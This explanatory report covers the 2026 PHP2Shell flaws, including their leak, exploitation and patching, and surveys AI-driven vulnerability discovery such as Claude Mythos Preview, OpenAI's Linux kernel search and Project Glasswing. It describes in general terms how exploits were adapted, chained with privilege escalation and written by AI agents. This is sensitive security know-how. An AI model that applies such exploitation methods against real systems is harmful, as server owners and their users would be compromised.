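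The embargo was due to end on Thursday 22 October. At around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. People copied an anonymous post on the technology forum Hacker News before it disappeared, and a picture of Calif's exploit tool also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP's developers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, about 23 hours after the leak.

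The blame is disputed. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the foundation accuses Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software. Daubois, who works on PHP's security reports, says several people chose not to wait. Including enough companies in an embargo to protect much of the web gives many people the chance to break it.

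Bad advice spread along with the leaked warning. The most repeated recommendation was to switch off one PHP setting, which helped only with part of one flaw. Rumours also gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10, while PHP rated them 9.2. Daubois advises trusting a leak about how serious a flaw is, but checking which flaw a suggested remedy addresses.

On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline rather than take the risk, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Some Japanese banks also took services offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators who spent the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected version, and how to confirm they had it.

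### Which conditions protected PHP servers?

Hardly any PHP servers ran a safe version. Tzadik and colleagues found that at least one of the flaws affected every PHP version of the past decade, going back to PHP 5.4. Daubois hadn't seen anyone demonstrate an exploit on the very old versions, though he thought the mistake behind the first flaw was even older. Most PHP servers exist to answer requests from strangers, so attackers could reach them. The first flaw was in code that nearly every request uses, so exploiting it didn't require a server to use any unusual feature.

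How a site ran PHP made more difference. Websites mainly run PHP either inside the Apache web server, using *mod_php*, or in separate processes that receive requests from a web server such as Nginx or Apache, using *PHP-FPM*. With mod_php, an outsider could trigger the first flaw before any of the site's own code ran, and researchers had a full exploit for the default settings. With PHP-FPM, the attack that the PHP Foundation confirmed went through the code of particular applications.

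The published accounts disagree about PHP-FPM. Daubois wrote that the researchers had no complete exploit for it, while Calif describes reliable exploits for both PHP-FPM and mod_php. The PHP Foundation's account is the most specific and supports Calif at least in part. So PHP-FPM servers were vulnerable, but attackers probably had to do more work for each application. Many sites avoided the easiest attack because they ran Nginx, the most common web server on Linux, which can't use mod_php.

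The PHP build was another obstacle. After the leak, a researcher who calls himself AndrewMohawk managed to trigger each of the flaws. But *Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) explains that running commands also required the memory addresses inside the target's PHP process, which depended on the PHP build, the type of processor and the server's setup.

Wiz had overcome the same difficulty by repeatedly testing its exploit and adapting it to each target. With AI, its researchers had working versions for several applications within hours. An attacker could also use the memory-reading flaw to learn the addresses that randomisation is supposed to hide. Memory randomisation therefore made each attack slower and more laborious, but not impossible.

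### Millions of attempts, few break-ins

Amazon recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the leak and four before the patch. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), mass scanning began soon after the patch came out. The early attempt may have come from an attacker who already knew about the flaws, or it may have been a test by someone covered by the embargo, as the earliest Log4j activity probably was.

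By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, attributed the lack of break-ins to this unexpected difficulty.

Counts of attempts are a poor guide to the number of attackers, as the Log4Shell records showed. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoy servers that, in 48 hours, recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. The first attempt reached the decoys about 16 hours before the patch, so the leak gave attackers a head start. The decoys only imitated PHP servers, so no attack on them could have succeeded.

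Many of the public exploit programs may not have worked either. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted that they varied in effectiveness and that some might have little to do with the real flaws. Someone who runs a useless program against a million websites still adds a million attempts to the count.

The first good evidence of success came from another decoy, on which the researcher Adel Karimi ran real PHP. An attacker read a large piece of the server's memory, then used addresses from it in a second request. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) considers this strong evidence that the attacker could run commands. Karimi's server used Apache with mod_php, the easiest setup to attack, and a PHP version from just before the fix. The attack therefore showed that somebody had a working exploit, but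 not that it would work on a typical website.

On 26 October CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to patch (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). The next day, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the extent of the attacks was still unclear and that the mass exploitation many had feared hadn't happened.

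Three days later the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws. Another company, Dream, reported that a group it believed to be Chinese had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Attackers had therefore been inside some networks for days when officials knew of no real victim. Early counts of break-ins are low partly because someone has to discover each one.

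### Firewalls with PHP inside

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes Dream's case, which resembles the table of conditions with real numbers. The attackers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls of one make. They narrowed these to about 5,000, and then to those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Of these, 240 matched a version of their exploit, and the attackers got into 24.

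That is about 0.13% of the firewalls the attackers found, but they chose the countries, so the figure doesn't measure the share that could be exploited. Their success rate in the last step is more informative, at one target in ten even with an exploit made for this product and a list of suitable versions. At least one firewall crashed and never came back online. Filters and patches may have stopped some of the other attempts, and Dream's records may be incomplete.

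To take full control of a firewall, the attackers had to combine PHP2Shell with a second flaw, in Linux, that allowed local privilege escalation. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, they only left themselves a way to return. They concentrated on the other two, which Dream believes belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. Dream is the only source for this claim, and CISA declined to comment on it.

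A flaw in PHP can also affect a firewall. Its owner may never have installed PHP and can't update it separately, so the fix has to come from the firewall's manufacturer, much as with Log4j. Variety protected websites, since two sites may differ in distributor, web server and application, and an attacker then has to adapt the exploit again. Firewalls largely lacked this protection because units of the same model and version run identical PHP builds, so one adaptation can work on every unit with the same software.

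The attackers also seem to have developed their own exploit very quickly, since most of the break-ins happened two or three days after the patch. Dream found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Nobody outside the group knows how much of the exploit the models wrote.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers and Greig reports 24 firewalls, but both describe Dream's investigation, so their totals shouldn't be added together. A separate case may be more serious. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions only attempts in its headline, but its summary reports that attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body.

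On 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline saying the exploit "ravages servers". The known break-ins at the end of October affected about thirty machines, and GreyNoise's six may include decoys. The true number is certainly higher, but nothing published by that date supported the headline.

### Who can get the fix?

PHP's developers fixed the flaws in the four branches they still supported. They released fixes for 17 more flaws on 19 November. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) lists the corrected versions.

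| PHP branch | October fix | November fix | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8.5.12 | 8.5.13 | continues |
| 8.4 | 8.4.27 | 8.4.28 | continues |
| 8.3 | 8.3.36 | 8.3.37 | continues |
| 8.2 | 8.2.35 | 8.2.36 | ends in December 2026 |
| 8.1, 8.0 and 7.4 | source code only | none | ended |
| 7.3 and older | none | none | ended |

The entry for 8.1, 8.0 and 7.4 comes from OffSeq, which lists corrected source code for these branches in October. That helps a hosting company whose staff can build PHP themselves, but not a small business with a seven-year-old website. The day before the release, Webb (2026) warned in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* that about 884,000 machines with unsupported PHP would get no fix at all, a warning that turned out to be somewhat too pessimistic.

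In August, the unsupported PHP versions 7 and 5 ran on more than a third of PHP sites, or about a quarter of all websites with a known server-side language, according to W3Techs. Some Linux distributors patch old versions for their own customers, so not all of these sites stayed vulnerable. But sites that still run PHP 8.2 will also lose support at the end of December, even if their owners installed both rounds of fixes.

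Version numbers are a poor guide to how many owners have patched. According to *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6. Ubuntu's maintainers add security fixes to the version they already ship instead of moving to a newer one. A survey that looked for 8.3.36 would count all these servers as vulnerable. A survey could also count a vulnerable server as patched, because a server can have the corrected files on its disk and keep running the old program until someone restarts it.

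PHP patches also reach servers slowly. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on AI and security at the PHP Foundation, compares PHP with a browser. Google can send a new version of Chrome directly to its users, but a PHP fix usually has to go through a Linux distributor or a hosting company first, and then an administrator has to install it.

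### The November flaws

Seven of the 17 flaws in the November release were critical. The best known, phpAfterShell, arises when PHP stops while saving a visitor's session data and leaves a damaged file, whose contents PHP may later turn into program objects. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes the flaw as a continuation of the October problem, and the precautions from October don't fully protect against it.

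In October, Tzadik and colleagues wrote that PHP's patch removed every variant of the flaws. But one of the critical flaws in November resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to their colleague Bar, and another was a different way to cause the same kind of error. Log4j's first fix was also incomplete.

The conditions for an attack were much stricter this time. Most of the critical flaws require settings that PHP doesn't use by default. phpAfterShell works with a default setting, but only if the website's own code contains pieces that an attacker can combine into something harmful, and not every application has them. Bar knew of no attacks by 19 November and recommended a routine upgrade, although these flaws had the same severity score as PHP2Shell. The score reflects how bad a successful attack would be and how easy it is in principle, but not how many machines it would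 work on.

### Did variety limit the damage, or preparation?

The BSI's remark suggests that differences between servers protected the web. AndrewMohawk's analysis supports this, as does the fact that Dream's attackers needed a separate exploit profile for each firewall version. Greig reports that dozens of experts expected attackers to need customised exploits in most cases.

Preparation could also explain this outcome. Several of the world's largest filtering services had protection ready before the leak, news of the flaws had spread widely by the next morning, and owners took hundreds of sites offline. If somebody had leaked the exploit in August, attackers would have faced neither a patch nor filters.

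Servers running unsupported PHP allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Most had no easy patch, and their owners are probably less likely to pay for filtering. If preparation had been the main protection, attackers should have taken over large numbers of these servers, but there was no sign of that by the end of October. This favours variety, though not decisively. No one had publicly demonstrated an exploit for old PHP versions, and attackers may have had little interest in neglected websites. Break-ins on those sites are also the least likely to be noticed.

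Variety probably mattered more in the first week, when working exploits were scarce and attackers aimed mostly at ordinary websites. But it protects servers only as long as adapting an exploit takes a lot of work. Suppose 200 adaptations would cover most PHP servers and each takes five hours. One person would need about six months of full-time work, and by then most owners who intend to patch would have done so. A hundred AI agents could finish in ten hours. Tzadik and colleagues suggest that complexity may no longer be a meaningful barrier at all. The October attacks don't yet support this, since the one large campaign that came to light targeted a single firewall product and failed on nine targets in ten.

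## What have AI systems found in widely shared code?

PHP2Shell was one of thousands of flaws that AI systems helped people find in shared components in 2026. The companies that built the systems published most of the figures and benefit when they are impressive. But running an exploit on a test machine shows whether it works, and maintainers have confirmed and fixed many of the flaws.

### Claude Mythos Preview

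Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At first the company gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so they could start repairing important software before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's researchers found with the model in about a month.

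The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could read the code, guess where a flaw might be, run the program to test the guess and try again without help. Each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, because hundreds of copies would otherwise often have found the same flaw. The model had already ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the researchers started at the top of the list. Another copy then checked each report and discarded flaws that would affect hardly anyone.

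| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | crash a machine over the network | about 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | take full control of some file servers over the network | several hours, hundreds of files |
| FFmpeg, a library for playing and converting video | 16 years | corrupt a few bytes of memory | several hundred runs, about $10,000 |

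The OpenBSD search found a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. OpenBSD checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, and an impossible starting point could crash the kernel. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs, and nobody could have known in advance which one would find it. The search also produced several dozen more findings.

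Like EternalBlue, the FreeBSD flaw was in a file-sharing service inside the kernel and let strangers run commands without a password. The service copied part of each request into a space in memory that could be too small for it. Two common defences were missing there, since the compiler hadn't added its usual check and FreeBSD doesn't load its kernel at a random address. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help. But only machines that run this file-sharing service are vulnerable, and far fewer machines run FreeBSD than Windows.

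The FFmpeg flaw is much less dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a working exploit for it. It is interesting because human reviewers had missed it since 2010, and so had the many people who tested FFmpeg by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes.

The model had less success with the Linux kernel. It found many memory flaws, and remote attackers could trigger many of them. But after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of these remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did achieve local privilege escalation, and in nearly a dozen cases it did so by combining two to four flaws.

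Carlini and colleagues believed the model had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outside experts checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. However, Anthropic sent them the most serious reports first, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the rest. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and Anthropic kept the details private. It published digital fingerprints of some of the reports so that readers can later check that it had them in April.

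### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Later that spring, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a local privilege escalation flaw in the Linux kernel. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reported that Theori's AI system, Xint Code, had found the flaw after examining the kernel for about an hour. According to Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, the search took a single prompt.

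Attackers had to adapt PHP2Shell to each build of PHP, but the same short Copy Fail exploit worked on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, so the variety among Linux systems gave little protection. The distributors apparently had no warning and had to prepare their updates after the exploit was public.

Copy Fail was most dangerous on systems where strangers' programs shared one kernel. Bugcrowd's examples include cloud machines that run several customers' programs, servers that build and test code for many projects, and the sandboxes in which AI systems run code. A customer with a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, was at less risk from other customers. Systems where ordinary programs couldn't use the kernel's encryption interface were safe.

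Two more local flaws, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, followed within weeks. Dirty Frag became public early because somebody noticed the fix in the kernel's open source code and worked out what it was for. AI's role in finding the flaws is clearest for Copy Fail.

In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, called the recent flaws very minor because few systems still have untrusted users. He saw no real increase in bug fixes, only more people who wanted to name a bug and publish an exploit.

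He is right about most laptops and servers that do one job for one company. But an intruder who gets in through another flaw also becomes an untrusted user, as attackers did on the firewalls they entered with PHP2Shell.

### From 500 kernel flaws per release to nearly 2,000

Kroah-Hartman's figures soon showed a large increase in the flaws fixed in each kernel release. Security specialists give each publicly known flaw an identification number, called a CVE number. TechSpot (2026) describes a chart of his in which releases from version 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 numbered flaws each. The count began climbing with version 7.0 and is now close to 2,000.

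This doesn't mean that the kernel has become four times as dangerous, because its developers give a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Kroah-Hartman's *Linux in the Land of LLMs* reports that they accepted 78,209 changes in 2025 and assigned about 100 CVE numbers a week, which is roughly one for every 15 changes. TechSpot reports that most of these flaws are minor or are in obsolete drivers, the code that operates particular hardware.

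Even the size of the increase is uncertain. A new kernel version comes out every eight or nine weeks, so 100 numbers a week would add up to 800 or 900 per release instead of 500. The two counts evidently measure different things. Compared with the weekly figure, the increase is a little more than twofold.

An increase in the number of flaws fixed mainly reflects more effort spent searching, plus any new mistakes programmers made in the meantime. Many of the flaws that AI found are older than the AI systems, so more searching probably explains most of the increase.

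### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest search of a single shared component came in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reported that one run of an automated system found 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

HotHardware's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) describes a system in which groups of AI agents worked in sequence. Scout agents looked for the parts of the Linux kernel most worth examining, and analyst agents read those parts and listed suspicious code. Triage agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a virtual machine, which removed the false alarms. Exploit agents tried to gain full control of the machine with the usual memory protections switched on, and the system drafted a patch for each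 flaw.

Most of the figures below come from OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The size of the whole kernel is calculated from the article's statement that the scouts selected 7% of the code.

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Whole kernel | about 40 million lines |
| Code that the scouts selected | 2.8 million lines |
| Flaws that the system could trigger | 1,724 |
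| Flaws with an exploit that gave full control | 948 |
| Exploits that also worked in a stricter test | 21 |

The stricter test used the setup of kernelCTF, a Google competition that pays people for breaking into a Linux machine with few features available to attack. Only 2% of the 948 exploits, or about 19, worked there. OpenAI's system produced them in one run, while human and AI competitors together had managed 26 such exploits in all of 2026.

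Several agent reports may describe the same flaw, because one mistake can crash the kernel in many ways and agents reading neighbouring code may each report it. Developers usually test for duplicates by fixing the cause of one crash and checking which other crashes stop. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the 948 flaws as distinct. Any such total still involves some judgment, because a mistake copied into ten drivers can reasonably count as one flaw or ten.

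People were already publicly discussing about a third of the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI says its model found, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). If that share holds for the 948 flaws, about 630 of them had not been discussed publicly.

OpenAI puts the cost of the search at about $1,280 per exploit. OpenNET compares this with hacking contests that pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit. A prize also has to cover failed attempts and be high enough to keep the winner from selling elsewhere. OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of the staff who built the system and checked its work. Including them could plausibly double or triple the total, which would still be well below the prizes.

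A drafted patch doesn't fix a flaw until the kernel's maintainers accept it and owners install it, so HotHardware overstates the result when it says that OpenAI "found and fixed" the flaws. *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (BeauHD, 2026) reports that human researchers reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them to the maintainers. OpenAI reported that the maintainers were working through the findings quickly.

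Smaller groups have also found many kernel flaws. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 different crashes, more than 20 of which had CVE numbers by October. Its researchers had to guide the model through the harder steps of one exploit, whereas OpenAI's system did this by itself. NebuSec, a group that builds bug-finding agents, reports finding over 300 kernel bugs and earning more than $200,000 in rewards. According to Red Hat, an Anthropic researcher used one of the company's older models to find a 23-year-old kernel flaw.

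### Browsers and OpenSSL

Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, according to Carlini and colleagues. In one case, the researchers and the model combined a browser flaw with two others to make a web page that could write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. This is more alarming than any of the Linux results, because people visit strangers' web pages all day. Anthropic kept the details private while the browser makers worked on fixes.

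The most specific counts are for Firefox. Anthropic sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. In November, BeauHD reported that OpenAI's newest security model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox.

Chromium has more users than Firefox, but the counts of flaws found in it are vaguer. NebuSec says its agent found several serious zero-days in V8, the part of Chromium that runs the small programs in web pages. V8 is also in Edge, Samsung Internet and many desktop programs, so each of these flaws probably reached further than any of the 81 in Firefox. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that the company's models had found critical flaws in major browsers and written patches for them, but it didn't break the total down by browser.

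The main AI results for OpenSSL come from the security company AISLE. According to Red Hat, AISLE's AI system found several flaws in OpenSSL and the download tool curl in late 2025 and early 2026. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers published fixes for twelve flaws, all reported by AISLE. They rated one high severity and most of the others low. NebuSec's agent has also found OpenSSL bugs.

Mythos Preview also found mistakes in several of the most popular encryption libraries, which Carlini and colleagues didn't name. Some of the mistakes would have let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. Fuzzing rarely finds flaws like these, because a library that accepts a forged certificate doesn't crash. To find them, the model had to compare what the code did with what it was supposed to do.

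### Do weaker models find the same flaws?

Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that OpenAI's new model found 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, about five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used in July. That implies about 190 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model's task was harder because maintainers had been fixing kernel flaws since July.

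Anthropic's tests suggest that stronger models improve more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Its researchers ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. But Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. When the researchers gave both models Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

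AISLE argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the choice of model hardly matters for much of the detection work. It says a company can run small, cheap models over all of its code, and that this coverage makes up for the models' lower skill. When AISLE gave small models the relevant pieces of code for some of the flaws that Anthropic had described, many of them recognised the problem. However, recognising a flaw in a few dozen lines is much easier than finding it among millions. AISLE also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells a system that doesn't depend on any one company's model.

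Its OpenSSL discoveries still support part of the argument because they came before Mythos Preview. The record of GLM-5.3 also supports part of it. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that usually lets anyone download its models. TechSpot reports that the model helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. "Critical" may be a looser standard there than in a count that requires a working exploit.

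Weaker models thus seem able to find many of the flaws, but someone still has to establish which are real and which matter. OpenAI's stronger model could do both by building the exploits. At two hours per report, an expert would need almost two years of full-time work to check 1,724 reports from a cheaper model, and longer if most were false alarms.

### Why a thousand flaws aren't a thousand ways into every machine

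All 948 of OpenAI's exploits require the attacker to already have access to the machine. An attacker with an account needs only one working exploit, and the others are useful mainly as replacements when the owner installs a patch. The number of flaws therefore affects how long machines stay vulnerable more than how many machines an attacker can reach.

Many of the flaws also sit in code that most machines never load. The Linux kernel supports thousands of devices, file formats and network protocols, and a typical server uses a small part of them. *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* describes a team of agents that found more than 20 numbered flaws. Two are in ksmbd, the kernel's own file-sharing server, and strangers can trigger them over the network without a password. They resemble EternalBlue but would reach fewer machines, because Windows ran its file-sharing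 service by default, while an administrator has to set up ksmbd, and most Linux file servers use Samba instead. A memory error that strangers can trigger also isn't yet a working exploit, as Anthropic learned with the remote Linux flaws it found.

The share of machines with at least one flaw depends on how the flaws are spread across modules. As an invented example, suppose there are 948 flaws, each in a module that 0.1% of machines load, and that machines load each module independently of the others. If every flaw is in a different module, about 61% of machines have at least one. If the flaws are all in 50 modules, only about 5% do. Real flaws tend to cluster, since a programmer who makes one mistake in a neglected driver has often made others.

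Published exploits may work only under certain conditions. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of those. The two exploits the researchers explain in detail both need a special network permission, which most carefully secured machines don't give to ordinary users. So at least a fifth of the listed flaws could give an attacker full control under some conditions, but fewer would do so on a carefully secured server.

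kernelCTF's restricted setup is a better guide to such a server than the total of 948. The figure of 21 is small, but it is still 21 more than the owner would like, and any one of them could be enough. None of these counts includes a demonstrated remote takeover of an ordinary Linux server, which is what a worm like WannaCry would need.

### Are flaws few or plentiful?

The value of each repair depends on how many flaws remain. If the kernel had 1,000 exploitable local flaws before OpenAI's search, fixing 948 would leave attackers few to find. If it had 50,000, the same repairs would hardly slow them down.

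The recent discoveries suggest that widely shared code still contains many flaws. Experts had examined OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel for decades, and AI systems still found old flaws in all three. The 948 flaws in the kernel came from 7% of its code. If the rest had as many per line, the total would be about 13,500. The number this model could exploit is probably lower, since the scouts chose the most promising code, but a better model would presumably find more in the same 7%.

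Other evidence suggests there are fewer flaws. Several groups found the PHP2Shell flaws within weeks of each other, and such bug collisions would be very rare if searchers were choosing at random from an enormous supply. About a third of the kernel flaws OpenAI found were already known. However, the collisions may only show that searchers look in the same places. Calif started from Esser's 2004 work, and anyone searching PHP for memory problems might have done the same.

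Repeating a search can reveal how close it is to running out. In an invented example, 50 runs produce 400 reports of 150 different flaws, and 80 of these flaws appear in only one report. A rule from statistics, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next report describes a new flaw as the number of flaws seen once divided by the number of reports:

80 / 400 = 20%

If only 8 flaws had appeared once, the chance would be 2%, and further runs would mostly waste money. But this measures only what that searcher can find. GPT-5.6 Sol could have stopped finding new kernel flaws in July and still missed most of the ones the newer model found in autumn.

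Comparing two different searchers gives an estimate that includes flaws neither has found. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the lake's fish. For software, if one searcher finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

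*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| 120 | 100 | 12 | 1,000 | 792 |
| 120 | 100 | 4 | 3,000 | 2,784 |

Each searcher finds the same number of flaws in every row, so the number of discoveries alone doesn't show whether a program is nearly clean or has thousands of flaws left. A small overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. If the overlap in the last row had by chance been 2 or 7 instead of 4, the estimate would have been 6,000 or about 1,700.

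The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false. Suppose a searcher has a 90% chance of finding each of a program's 100 easy flaws and a 2% chance of finding each of its 2,000 hard ones. Two independent searchers will each find about 130 flaws, with about 82 in common. The formula then gives a total of roughly 207, when the true number is 2,100. Using two AI models with similar training may make this error worse, because the same flaws are likely to be easy for both to find.

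Other problems push the estimate up. Anthropic deliberately reduced the overlap between its agents by telling them to look at different files. Comparing OpenAI's July and autumn results would also be misleading, because the autumn search couldn't find the July flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For a fair comparison, both searchers would need the same version of the code.

If the flaws OpenAI found were a fair sample of those in the kernel, the reported third would mean that everyone else together had already found about a third of the total. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI and others are both more likely to find the easy flaws. The overlap makes an extremely large supply of easily exploitable flaws less likely, but it is only weak evidence about the hard ones.

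The number of flaws may also depend on their kind. Local flaws in the whole kernel are clearly plentiful, at least for now. Flaws that work in kernelCTF's restricted setup could be much rarer, and they would be easier to study. OpenAI could run its system on a kernel from the start of 2026 and count how many of the year's 26 winning exploits use flaws that the system finds. If the system found nearly all of those flaws and only a few dozen others, that would be good evidence that such flaws are few. The test would need a model with no exposure to the winners' published explanations, since it might otherwise just reproduce them.

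## Does shared code make defence easier as well as attack?

Each OpenAI patch that the Linux kernel's maintainers accept protects every machine that installs it. Defenders of shared code can therefore spread their costs across many machines, as attackers can. OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the kernel comes to less than a tenth of a cent for each of the three billion Android devices that Google counted in 2021, though phones never load much of the flawed code. A firm that searches a program with only one customer has to charge that customer the whole cost.

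Popular code also attracts more researchers and larger rewards for reporting flaws. AI companies now give its defenders strong models before attackers can get them. But a fix helps only the people who install it. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, stresses that an improvement in a shared component has to reach the systems that depend on it.

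### Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with twelve major technology companies, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and soon had about 50 members. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan among the members. Members search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports flaws to the maintainers.

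Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and Firefox's makers fixed 271 flaws in a single version. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. Before wolfSSL's developers fixed it, an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate of a bank's website.

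Outsiders can't check most of these totals. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find in their own products, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust the figures without seeing the details.

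Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme, according to *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports another $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. Credits let people run Anthropic's models without paying, so they cost the company less than their face value. They fund the search for bugs but not maintainers' time. Anthropic's cash donations to open-source security groups in April totalled $4 million.

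OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June with the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' engineers ask a project's maintainers what would help, then check the AI's findings and remove duplicates before reporting the rest. They also work with the maintainers on patches. The first projects included the download tool curl and the programming languages Python and Go. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes 64 proposed code changes, some of which improved a project's automatic security checks instead of fixing one flaw. Each project now gets six months of ChatGPT Pro and a week of an engineer's time, which adds up to at least 72 weeks of skilled work for the 72 codebases under review.

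The table compares the open-source results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. Trail of Bits publishes a running total for Patch the Planet.

| | Glasswing, May | Glasswing, November | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 | 72 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 2,055 |
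| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 | 472 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% | 23% |

Patch the Planet's share may be higher because its engineers write patches. But Trail of Bits counts a fix as soon as the maintainers accept it, while Anthropic waits until they release it. Some of the 2,055 issues may also be ordinary bugs.

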